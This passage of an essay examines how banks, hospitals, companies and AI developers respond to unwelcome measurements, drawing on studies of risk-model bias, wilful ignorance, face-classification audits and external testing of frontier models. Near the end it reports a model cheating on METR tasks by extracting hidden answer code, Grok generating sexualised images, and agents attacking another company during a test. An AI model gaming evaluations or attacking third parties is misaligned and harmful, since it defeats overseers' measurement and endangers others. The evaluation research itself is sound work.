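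A bank could still be making honest mistakes if the shock that reduced its capital also made its model fail. The researchers addressed this possibility using a threshold in the international rules. Regulators set a bank's capital requirement at 3 times its value-at-risk if it has had four or fewer exceptions in the past year, which is the safe zone. From the fifth exception, the multiplier rises in steps, reaching 4 at the tenth, and the bank has to justify its model to its regulator. A bank with three exceptions in the last three quarters can expect to stay just inside the safe zone, so it has a strong reason to be careful. A bank with four can expect to leave the zone even if it reports honestly, so it has less to lose by understating its risk. But the quality of a bank's model should not change suddenly between three and four exceptions.

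Banks that expected to stay in the safe zone averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and those just outside it averaged 2.38. A narrower comparison found averages of 0.50 for banks with two or three recent exceptions and 2.48 for banks with four to seven. These gaps are consistent with incentives mattering, but the group outside the zone contains only 24 quarterly reports. The incentive is also less clear than the researchers suggest, because each further exception still raises the multiplier for a bank outside the zone. Exceptions also cluster, so a bank with four recent ones may just be having a turbulent year.

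Under some simplifying assumptions, the researchers estimate that a bank with capital one standard deviation lower understated its value-at-risk by about 20%. The average capital charge for trading risk in 2008 was about $1.7 billion, so this would have lowered an average bank's charge by roughly $330 million, less than 1% of its core capital. The distortion was modest next to the shuttle managers' estimates, but it was largest when it could do the most damage. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers failed, the same shortfall in capital came with more than four extra exceptions.

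### Different risks for the same loan

Large companies often borrow from several banks at once through a single syndicated loan. Each large bank in the group has to tell US regulators how likely it thinks the borrower is to default. They are all describing the same borrower at the same time, so their answers should be close. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the answers of 15 banks on 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan they calculated how far a bank was from the middle of the group:

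$$\Delta PD_{i,j,t} = PD_{i,j,t} - PD^{\text{median}}_{j,t}$$

where $PD_{i,j,t}$ is the probability of default that bank $i$ reported for loan $j$ in quarter $t$.

The banks differed consistently in the default probabilities they reported. On average, one bank's were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it. These differences alone do not show a motive, because honest analysts can disagree, but banks with less capital tended to report lower risks. Each percentage point reduction in a bank's capital ratio was associated with estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower, which is about a tenth of the typical loan's 0.7% default probability.

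Plosser and Santos considered several innocent explanations:

- Bad modelling would make a bank's estimates inaccurate, but there is no obvious reason why it should make them too low.
- Some banks may simply be more relaxed about risk and so hold less capital. But the pattern was still there when the researchers compared each bank with itself at other times.
- A bank may join only those loans that it honestly thinks are safe. But the pattern was at least as strong for new loans that the bank itself had arranged, where it has less choice about taking part.

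The bias was also larger for big loans, where it would save more capital, and for privately held companies, where outsiders could check less.

The most telling evidence comes from interest rates. Banks charge riskier borrowers more, so a loan's rate partly reflects how risky the bank thinks the borrower is. At banks with plenty of capital, the default probabilities reported to regulators explained the rates fairly well. At banks with little capital they explained less, which suggests that those banks left some of what they knew about their borrowers out of their reports. However, a bank may also set its rates to win business or please a long-standing client.

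Plosser and Santos compared banks' risk estimates with one another but did not check them against later defaults, so their study can show that a bank's estimates were relatively low but not that they were wrong. They cite research on German banks by Behn and colleagues that did make this check. When those banks began using their own models to set capital requirements, they reported lower default probabilities for the loans covered by the models, but those loans defaulted more often than the others. The peer-reviewed version of Plosser and Santos's study, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), keeps their main findings.

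### Companies that cleaned up

Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied environmental ratings that help investors avoid polluting companies. They predicted that poorly rated companies would respond most, especially if they could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving, and found that poorly rated companies did later improve.

Luck could also produce some of this pattern. A company may get a poor rating after an unusually dirty year and then return to normal without changing anything. Likewise, a company may get a good rating after an unusually clean year and then get worse. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study which found that companies that received favourable ratings from the agency KLD in the early 1990s performed worse afterwards. They may have relaxed once they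 had a good rating, or their earlier results may have been better than they could sustain.

Comparing rated companies with unrated ones is less vulnerable to this problem. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) tracked toxic emissions from companies that KLD began to rate between 2001 and 2004 and from companies it did not rate. Chicago Booth reports that companies responded to being rated whether their rating was good or bad. Emissions in pounds are harder to dispute than a rating. But American companies estimate and report their own toxic emissions, so some of the reported reduction could be false, and KLD did not choose companies at random.

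### When organisations improve, game or merely object

In Berwick and Wald's survey, many hospital leaders objected to the mortality data whatever their own figures showed, probably because objecting is very easy. Objections are also a poor guide to what an organisation will do next. Hospitals with high mortality were more likely than others to report that the data had caused them problems, but they were also more likely to have used it. Only 31% of all the hospitals had used the data, so most did little except complain. They could do so with little consequence, since only 20% said that publication had caused them any trouble.

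Gaming seems to need both a reason to care about the number and some control over it that outsiders can't easily check. Surgeons could see signs of illness that did not appear in the state's records, and banks could choose the assumptions in their models. When either condition is missing, the incentive has less effect. Banks' estimates were less biased for companies with publicly traded shares, about which more information is available to everyone. The recoding at Mid Staffordshire was also hard to judge because only the trust's own staff had compared the codes with the notes.

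Organisations are more likely to improve when improving costs less than the alternatives, as Chatterji and Toffel predicted, and when somebody acts on the measurement, as the patients who left New York's worst hospitals did. They may also game the measurement while they improve, as when a hospital trains its surgeons better but still turns away its riskiest patients.

The people who design a measurement can change this balance. Dranove and colleagues suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, because a hospital has much less control over who arrives with a heart attack than over who has surgery. Regulators can similarly compare what several banks report about the same loan. But Plosser and Santos warn that if banks expect this comparison, they may report what they think the other banks will say instead of their own view of the borrower.

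## Controlled experiments on unwelcome information

The researchers who studied hospitals and banks had to work with differences that already existed between institutions. A bank that is short of capital may also differ from other banks in ways that nobody recorded. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to groups and changing one thing between the groups, such as who gains from a choice. If the groups then behave differently, the cause is either that change or chance. The drawback is that the participants are often students or online workers deciding about a few dollars.

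### Choosing not to look

An official who never commissions a risk estimate may want to avoid the duty it could create, or may just not have thought of it. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, designed a game that reproduces the temptation. A player chooses between two options, A and B, which decide how much the player and a stranger earn. A coin toss determines which of two versions they play:

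| | Their interests conflict | Their interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | Player $6, stranger $1 | Player $6, stranger $5 |
| Player chooses B | Player $5, stranger $5 | Player $5, stranger $1 |

Some players knew they were in the version where interests conflict. Others knew only that the two versions were equally likely, but they could click a button for free to find out which one they were in. Players who didn't click could take the $6 without learning whether the extra dollar cost the stranger four.

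Of the 19 players who knew that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, 74% made the fair choice and gave up the dollar. Of the 32 who could click to find out, 44% did not. Among the players in this second group whose interests did conflict with the stranger's, only 37% made the fair choice, and everyone who had stayed ignorant took the $6. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

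Clicking a button takes a little effort, though, so some players may not have bothered. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment with the same title, recruited 54 students and gave those who had to decide two folders that took equal effort to open. One revealed the stranger's payoffs and the other hid them. The students also took their pay from envelopes in private, so not even the experimenters knew who had chosen what. Even so, 53% opened the folder that hid the payoffs. When interests conflicted, seven of the nine students who knew this chose fairly (78%), but only two of nine (22%) did when they could avoid knowing. If the chance to avoid knowing had made no difference, luck would produce a drop that large about 3% of the time.

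That experiment was tiny, but many others have since had similar results. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by Linh Vu and colleagues, pools 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. About 40% of them avoided the information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when participants received it automatically. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (2025), by Grossman and Hua, examines 14 published studies that used versions of this game. Across studies, the proportion of participants who didn't look ranged from 16% to 73%.

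### How much of the ignorance is an excuse

In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, Vu and Margarita Leib, two of the researchers behind the pooled analysis, argue that some of this ignorance is deliberate. People who chose to look at the information were seven percentage points more likely to be generous than people who received it without asking. If those who didn't look had only been lazy or confused, Vu and Leib reason, the people who chose to look should have been no more generous than those who were given the information. They conclude that people stay ignorant at least partly to protect themselves from their own judgement.

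The same argument does not rule out indifference as the only cause, although they say it does. Someone who will take the larger sum whatever the information shows has no use for it. If such people don't look, those who do will be more generous on average, even if nobody wants an excuse to be selfish.

Indifference cannot fully explain why people avoid the information. Out of 100 people who receive it automatically, about 55 choose generously. Out of 100 who have to ask for it, about 60 ask, and about 37 of those choose generously. So roughly 18 of the 40 who don't ask would have been generous if they had been told. Those 18 either wanted an excuse or weren't paying attention, and the pooled figures don't separate the two groups.

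In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) separated the wish to excuse a selfish choice from other reasons for avoiding information by changing who received the money. Some participants played the usual game. For others, the money they would have received went to a third person, so they had no selfish choice to excuse. Both groups had the same options and the same way of getting the information.

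In a version with 222 undergraduates, 62% avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and 41% avoided it when it was not. The desire to look good, to oneself or to others, therefore explains at most 21 of the 62 percentage points, or about 34% of the avoidance. In three online versions with smaller payments, it explained between 19% and 24%.

Exley and Kessler then removed nearly every reason to stay ignorant. The player earned 50 cents either way, and looking could only reveal which option would help the stranger at no cost to the player. When people already knew which option that was, 92% chose it. But when they had to look to find out, 44% of players in one study and 47% in another did not look. In another version of the second study, players had to say yes or no to the information before they could continue, and avoidance fell from 47% to 25%. The question probably helped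 people who were confused, inattentive or reluctant to open another screen.

Grossman and Hua attribute more ignorance to strategy than Exley and Kessler do. They cite experiments in which players readily looked at the information once ignorance no longer excused selfishness, even though looking required an action. Many of Exley and Kessler's participants, however, stayed ignorant even when they had nothing to excuse. Both accounts allow for some deliberate avoidance, but Exley and Kessler's results make it risky to infer a motive from a missing measurement.

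Many of the bridge owners who had never calculated the risk of a collapse may have behaved like the inattentive players. When the NTSB asked them to calculate it and published their answers, each owner had to decide openly whether to do so. A similar change roughly halved avoidance in the laboratory. Refusing after such a request is much stronger evidence that an owner does not want to know than simply never having done the calculation.

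Grossman and Hua cite work by Bartling, Engl and Weber showing that ignorance can also protect a decision-maker from blame. If the public forgives an official who never asked about a risk more readily than one who asked and did nothing, then officials, much like the companies in Viscusi's study, have a reason not to ask.

### Disliking the person who brings the number

An institution that can't avoid a number may turn on whoever produced it, as Greek prosecutors did with Andreas Georgiou. Suspicion of an analyst is sometimes reasonable, because analysts choose the method and may have an interest in the result. In *Shooting the Messenger*, John, Blunden and Liu (2019) studied people who had no influence over the news they delivered.

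In the first of 11 experiments by John and colleagues, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won $2, then handed it to a colleague to read out. Participants who lost rated the colleague less likeable than winners did. *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes another experiment, in which people imagined that one nurse gave them the result of a skin biopsy and a second arranged their next hospital appointment. Bad news made them like the first nurse less but did not affect their opinion of the second. John and colleagues also found that this dislike was distinct from a reaction to information people disagreed with.

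Dislike of the messenger was stronger when the news was unexpected or seemed arbitrary. People who imagined a three-hour flight delay felt more dislike for the employee who announced it if the airport had given their departure slot to another plane. John and colleagues think people try to make sense of chance events, partly by imagining that somebody nearby intended them. In one experiment, participants guessed whether the main headline in the next day's Wall Street Journal would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong tended to believe that the assistant who told them had wanted them to lose.

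Losing 50 cents, or only imagining a situation as participants did in several of the experiments, is not much like learning that one's hospital has too many deaths. People can also like someone less without rejecting what they report, although participants in one experiment also judged bearers of bad news to be less competent. Still, if people suspect the motives of someone who merely reports a result, a manager's claim that an analyst is biased is poor evidence of bias. It is also poor evidence that the manager is lying, because the participants had nothing to gain by faking their suspicion.

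Participants disliked the messenger less when they knew the messenger meant well. Analysts might therefore get a fairer hearing if they explain a measurement's purpose before anyone knows the result, though a manager who expects to lose their job because of the result may be harder to reassure.

### Figures that contradict a politician's views

People can also accept that a number is honest and still misread it. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether politicians interpret evidence less accurately when it conflicts with what they already believe. The researchers chose a question on which Danish politicians disagree: whether public bodies or private companies provide better public services. The study involved 954 local politicians, according to Quartz's *Researchers have shown that politicians don't let facts get in the way*. The researchers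 randomly assigned them to groups and gave them raw data on public or private services, including schools and road maintenance.

An invented table shows how raw data can leave room for misreading:

| | Satisfied users | Dissatisfied users |
|---|---|---|
| Public road service | 240 | 60 |
| Private road service | 90 | 10 |

The private service does better, with 90% of its users satisfied compared with 80% for the public one. But a supporter of public services may look only at the public service's 240 satisfied users, while a supporter of private services has a reason to work out the percentages.

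The politicians tended to interpret the data in line with their existing attitudes. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports the same pattern in all three of the researchers' examples, and largely the same results among ordinary voters. So holding office does not seem to have caused the bias.

The researchers had expected more evidence to weaken the influence of politicians' attitudes, but it strengthened that influence. This is hard to defend as reasonable caution. Someone with good grounds for a belief should need strong evidence to abandon it, but each additional piece of evidence against it should still make them less sure. Suppose a politician is 90% sure that public road maintenance is better, and then sees figures that are three times as likely if private maintenance is better. The politician should now be 75% sure, and after three independent sets of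 such figures, only 25% sure.

However, the study measured reactions at a single sitting. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, expect evidence to change attitudes eventually, because few politicians can deny unambiguous evidence for long and stay credible.

These politicians misread figures that contradicted their views on how to run public services, even though nothing in the figures implied that they were to blame. This fits Rayner's theory of uncomfortable knowledge better than it fits blame avoidance. The experiment also shows how people would have treated the opposite result, which case studies can rarely do. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so researchers can compare how they handle welcome and unwelcome figures. But a comparison of groups can't show whether a particular politician would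 have read the opposite result more carefully.

### Having to justify a judgement

If people misread unwelcome figures, making them explain their reasoning might help. In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments and concluded that it helps only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it, because those who have already committed themselves mostly look for reasons why they were right. Their audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement. People also shouldn't know what the audience thinks, because those who know tend to adopt that view.

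Public inquiries rarely meet these conditions because they usually question managers after a disaster, when the managers have long since committed themselves. An independent reviewer who questions an estimate before anyone has relied on it comes much closer to meeting them.

In 2017 Welton Chang and colleagues, including Tetlock, reported on a ten-month forecasting tournament in which they randomly assigned more than a thousand people to answer for their methods, their accuracy, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. This complicates the earlier advice of Lerner and Tetlock, who thought that people judge better when they answer for their process than when they answer for the outcome. However, tournament forecasters soon find out whether they were right, while a bridge owner does not, so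 for rare disasters there may be little choice but to judge the process.

Julian Christensen, one of the researchers on the Danish study, and the public administration scholar Donald Moynihan tested whether requiring people to justify their answers would correct the bias found in that study. The requirement reduced the bias among voters, but politicians were more resistant. Christensen and Moynihan lean towards the explanation that something about the job makes politicians resistant, though they did not design the experiment to test this. If the cause were the kind of person who enters politics, voters with a strong interest in politics should have resisted too, but they were the voters it helped most. Politicians spend much of their working lives defending positions in public, so a request for justification may prompt them to argue rather than reconsider.

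### From the laboratory to the institution

None of these experimenters asked people to judge a risk figure that implicated their own organisation. A researcher could adapt Exley and Kessler's method to do this, giving bridge managers the same collapse estimate and supporting data but telling half of them that it concerned a bridge they run and the other half that it concerned someone else's. If the first group found more fault with the estimation method, their responsibility for the bridge would be the cause. The researcher would still need to check which criticisms were correct.

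The percentages from these experiments are a poor guide to how often institutions avoid information. Grossman and Hua report that small changes in a question's wording had large effects in pilot studies, and that some researchers found no wilful ignorance, for example in Norwegian samples. Evidence from choices outside the game is also mixed. Grossman and Hua describe a 2025 study of whether eating meat leads people to avoid information about its harms, in which the conclusions depended on details of the design.

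The stakes are also much larger for an institution than for players in these experiments. Grossman and Hua report that players avoid information less when being fair costs them less, which suggests that an owner facing a repair bill of millions might avoid information more than someone who risks a dollar. But an institution can't count on staying anonymous, and its lawyers may advise for or against measuring.

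In the game, one person decides whether to look and then lives with the choice. In a large organisation, a risk can go uncalculated without anyone choosing ignorance, because an engineer may not calculate a figure that nobody requested, while a director assumes that an engineer would have spoken up. Colleagues can also reinforce one another's mistakes. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, an essay on these experiments, observes that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it, and Bénabou's model gives one reason why whole groups might do so. However, an organisation, unlike a lone player, can pay someone else to look for bad news, as NASA did when it had independent testers try to break the shuttle's software.

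## How AI developers and governments have reacted to outside measurement

Anyone with an account can test a released AI product and publish the result without asking the developer. A developer that dislikes the result can only object afterwards. Before release, outsiders need the developer's permission to test the product, and the developer can attach conditions and may be able to decide whether anyone else sees the result.

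### Errors in classifying faces

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of members of parliament, 46% of whom had darker skin. Every program did worst on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the paper to the companies about seven weeks before publicly naming them.

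In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, a small company. The table shows the percentage-point gap between each program's error rates for the groups it classified worst and best.

| | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
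| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

The three companies in the first audit had all released better versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two within a day of each other, after about six months. Naming competitors side by side probably put pressure on each of them. But nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so those two may have been improving too. The three audited companies could also have tuned their programs to this kind of photograph, because the first paper explained how to assemble a similar set of photographs.

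Amazon called the new paper "misleading" the day after it came out. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who managed AI at the company's cloud business, objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version of Rekognition and had not disclosed their confidence threshold, the minimum confidence score at which a tester counts the program's answer. He also objected that they had tested facial analysis, which estimates features such as gender, when the public was worried about facial recognition, which police use to match a face to a name.

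The complaint about confidence is stronger than it may sound. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, which excluded the photographs that were hardest for its program to classify. A customer who uses every answer will see something like the higher rate, and one who discards the doubtful answers will get no answer for some people. However, Amazon recommended the 99% threshold for police matching faces, and Wood's post acknowledges that people searching a photo library often accept less certain results.

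Amazon was also right that the two tasks differ. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, made the same objection, so it did not come only from a company defending its product. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 face-matching algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The audit could not prove anything about police use because it measured a different task, but the suspicion it raised was reasonable.

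Amazon's position is weaker on timing. Buolamwini said she had sent the company early results seven months before publication and heard nothing back, according to SBS's *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased*. Wood complained that the researchers had ignored Amazon's offers to collaborate. The version they tested was outdated by January 2019, as he said, but that doesn't make the result wrong about the product Amazon was selling the previous August.

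To check whether the danger was real, Amazon ran the newer version on more than 12,000 photographs from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between them. It also tested face matching at the 99% threshold and found no false matches. A threshold that strict also misses more true matches, and Wood gave no figure for those. His post did not include the data behind either test, so outsiders had to take Amazon's word for the results. Amazon had a similar complaint about the researchers.

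### Counting harmful posts and images on X

In July 2023, Elon Musk's social media company, X Corp., sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British-American campaign group, over studies that found more antisemitic and anti-Muslim posts on the platform after Musk bought it. According to The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*, X accused the Center of improperly accessing its data and of trying to scare away advertisers by picking out posts to "falsely claim" that harmful content overwhelmed the site.

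The accusation that the Center hand-picked posts could be sound, since a hand-picked sample cannot show how common something is. But X did not sue for defamation, so it never asked the court to decide whether the Center's findings were false. The judge dismissed the suit in March 2024 and wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". EFF, a digital rights group, considers it typical of lawsuits meant to make criticism expensive. X was in the best position to settle whether the Center's counts were accurate, because it held every post and could have had someone independent count a random sample.

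A later count by the Center did use a random sample. Around the end of 2025, users were asking Grok, the chatbot built into X, to undress people in photographs. The Center sampled 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days and used software to help classify them, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Center estimated that 65% of the 4.6 million, or about 3 million, were sexualised, including about 23,000 that showed children.

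With a sample this large, chance hardly affects the main figure. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times0.35}{20{,}000}}\approx 0.0066$$

or about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is less certain because it implies only about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about how old somebody looks.

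How the Center classified the images matters far more. It counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. The news aggregator Particle.news adds in a summary, *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, that the Center did not look at users' requests or the original photographs, or determine consent. Its total could therefore include a swimwear model's own holiday picture and does not show how many people Grok undressed against their will.

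The New York Times (2026) separately made a deliberately cautious estimate. It counted only images of women, over nine days, and found that at least 41% of 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised. The two counts would not be expected to match, because they differ in period, definition and method. But even if a third of the images on the Center's list were innocent, about 2 million would remain. The criticisms show why 3 million should not be quoted as the number of victims, but they give little reason to doubt that the problem was enormous.

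The US government then acted against the Center's head, Imran Ahmed, a British citizen with permanent residence in the United States. In December 2025 the State Department announced it would deny visas to him and four other Europeans, accusing them of trying to "coerce" American platforms into censorship. TRT World's *I won't be bullied away from my life's work* reports that one official called him a "key collaborator" in the previous administration's efforts to "weaponise the government" against citizens. Ahmed sued to prevent his arrest and deportation. In an interview in Dawn's *Tech campaigner decries US ‘punishment’ after visa sanctions* (2026), he described the ban as punishment for the Center's research and advocacy on social media and AI.

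The ban cannot have been a reaction to the Grok count, which the Center published a month later. The stated complaint was about what the Center had urged others to do, and the department did not dispute any particular figure. When an organisation both measures a harm and campaigns against it, it is hard to tell which activity officials are reacting to, because those who dislike the measurements can point to the campaign. A federal judge dismissed Ahmed's suit on 8 September because she lacked jurisdiction, though she thought he "very well may have valid causes of action" (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). No court has yet ruled on the government's motive, but other foreign researchers in the United States now know that they may have to fight deportation if they publish such work.

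### Testing with the developer's permission

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several developers let outside organisations test these models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The developers choose the testers and set the terms.

OpenAI has published more about its terms for outside testers than most developers have. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts, which require testers to get written approval before publishing their work and treat anything they learn from an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. The company offers to pay testers, never makes payment depend on the result, and says it reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

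The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected the terms of other developers in late 2025:

| Developer | What happened to outside results |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Testers could publish after the company's review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | The same for unreleased models, but no approval needed for independent tests of released ones |
| Google DeepMind | Its own staff rated the results and wrote the reports, without naming the testers |
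| xAI | Testers, whom it did not name, could publish after its review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Testers could publish without approval once the model was out |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for the latest models from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Confidentiality is a sound reason for some review. A report that explains exactly how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous, and a company may want to keep its techniques from rivals. Both concerns apply whether the results are favourable or unfavourable. But outsiders can't see how a company uses its right of approval. If a developer blocked a damaging conclusion, the public would probably never learn of it, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

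METR, a non-profit that tests how long and complicated a task AI models can complete, was unusually open about OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone at their request. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and that readers shouldn't treat the arrangement as robust oversight.

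Testers may also hold back without being asked. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because developers give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers said they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Many share a connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Chan attributes these problems to the voluntary arrangement, but a company racing its competitors might rush its testers even if it did not fear what they would find.

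### A result that depended on how to score cheating

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a tester's choice of method can matter. METR gives a model software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve that is equivalent to

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the person's time and $\beta$ measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The "time horizon" $h$ is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

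GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded those attempts, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours.

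Such a spread comes from how the tester scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. If these were the only data and $\beta$ were 1, the time horizon would be about 7, 16 or 37 hours.

There are reasons for each choice. A model that can only get the answer by stealing it hasn't shown that it can do the work, so a customer should prefer the low figure. But if the model could have solved the task honestly and took an easier route, counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability. Someone worried about dangerous AI might also count finding and exploiting a hidden weakness as an ability in itself.

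It is unclear which figure OpenAI would prefer. A high one would help sell the model, but might also suggest that it had reached the company's own danger threshold for speeding up AI research, which would bring stricter duties. METR declined to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement, but still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals and fell short of the threshold. That judgement may well be right, but it rests partly on other test scores that OpenAI itself shared.

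### Developers' objections to benchmarks

OpenAI has also criticised tests of AI models in general terms. In February 2026 it published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which models fix faults in real software. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the automatic checks for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. The benchmark has 500 problems, so about 16% of them had faulty checks. A perfect programmer would score no more than about 84%, except by luck or by having seen the answers.

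The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This raises the models' scores, including those of OpenAI's own, so the company was not just looking for excuses for low scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later rated the benchmark "Flawed" as well. But OpenAI looked for faulty checks only among problems that models had failed, so its audit could not find checks that were too lenient and passed wrong solutions. Staff at Mid Staffordshire made a similar choice when they reviewed the diagnoses with the worst death rates. OpenAI's objection still looks sound, but the company had little to lose by making it, because a benchmark of coding skill puts little blame on anyone.

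OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) applies the same approach to tests of dangerous abilities. It lists reasons a score can be too low, such as broken problems or a model that refuses to answer, and reasons it can be too high, such as cheating. In one example, which goes against OpenAI's commercial interest, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to 6 once reviewers removed successes that came from cheating.

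OpenAI published this list a month before METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't be accused of inventing the criteria to explain that result away. OpenAI also asks testers to run its models through Codex, its own coding tool, because a model tested with only a basic setup may not show all it can do. This will tend to raise the scores of OpenAI's models, but it is still the right advice for a test of danger, since an attacker will use the best tools available. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models performed up to 59% better on one set of hacking tests when allowed ten times as much processing.

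### Pledges to pause

Besides disputing a test, developers can change what their own danger thresholds require them to do. Anthropic's policy for managing dangerous capabilities used to commit the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, in some cases with a similar condition about competitors. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

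The condition has a serious rationale, since a careful company that stops while careless ones continue may prevent nothing and leave them in front. But the companies already had competitors when they first made the pledges, so they could have made this argument then. They came to find it persuasive as their models approached the thresholds, and JPMorgan's managers found reasons to raise their own limits at roughly the same stage. Still, the companies may have hoped at first that rivals or governments would adopt similar rules, and then seen that they hadn't.

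The condition also weakens the pledge because each company judges for itself whether it is far enough ahead, and companies near the front will usually think that somebody is close behind. If every developer waits for the others, the thresholds bind none of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing together, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the institute, each offer depends on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify, and nobody has defined what would trigger a pause.

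Companies' actions may differ from their promises. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, after its AI agents attacked another company during a test, though no numerical threshold required the pause.

### Grades for nine companies

The *AI Safety Index* assigns responsibility directly by grading companies' safety practices, though it doesn't estimate how likely a disaster is. Seven outside reviewers considered 37 indicators, and the institute that publishes the index averaged their grades. The institute also sent each company a questionnaire, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports which companies did not reply.

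| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the questionnaire received the five highest grades. If answering had nothing to do with the grade, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, and the answers give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, so the pattern does not show on its own that companies with poor practices had something to hide. Alibaba finished only 0.01 behind Z.ai, so a reply from Alibaba might have changed their order.

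xAI is a similar case. It answered the institute's questions in 2025, when it ranked fourth, but did not answer in 2026 and fell to seventh. Its silence came before the lower grade, so it wasn't a reaction to that grade and may have caused part of the fall.

Mistral, the French company that came last in the index, publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that customers can run and change the models themselves. In a statement to Axios, it argued that the index penalises this approach, because its customers decide which safety controls they need. It added that a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk.

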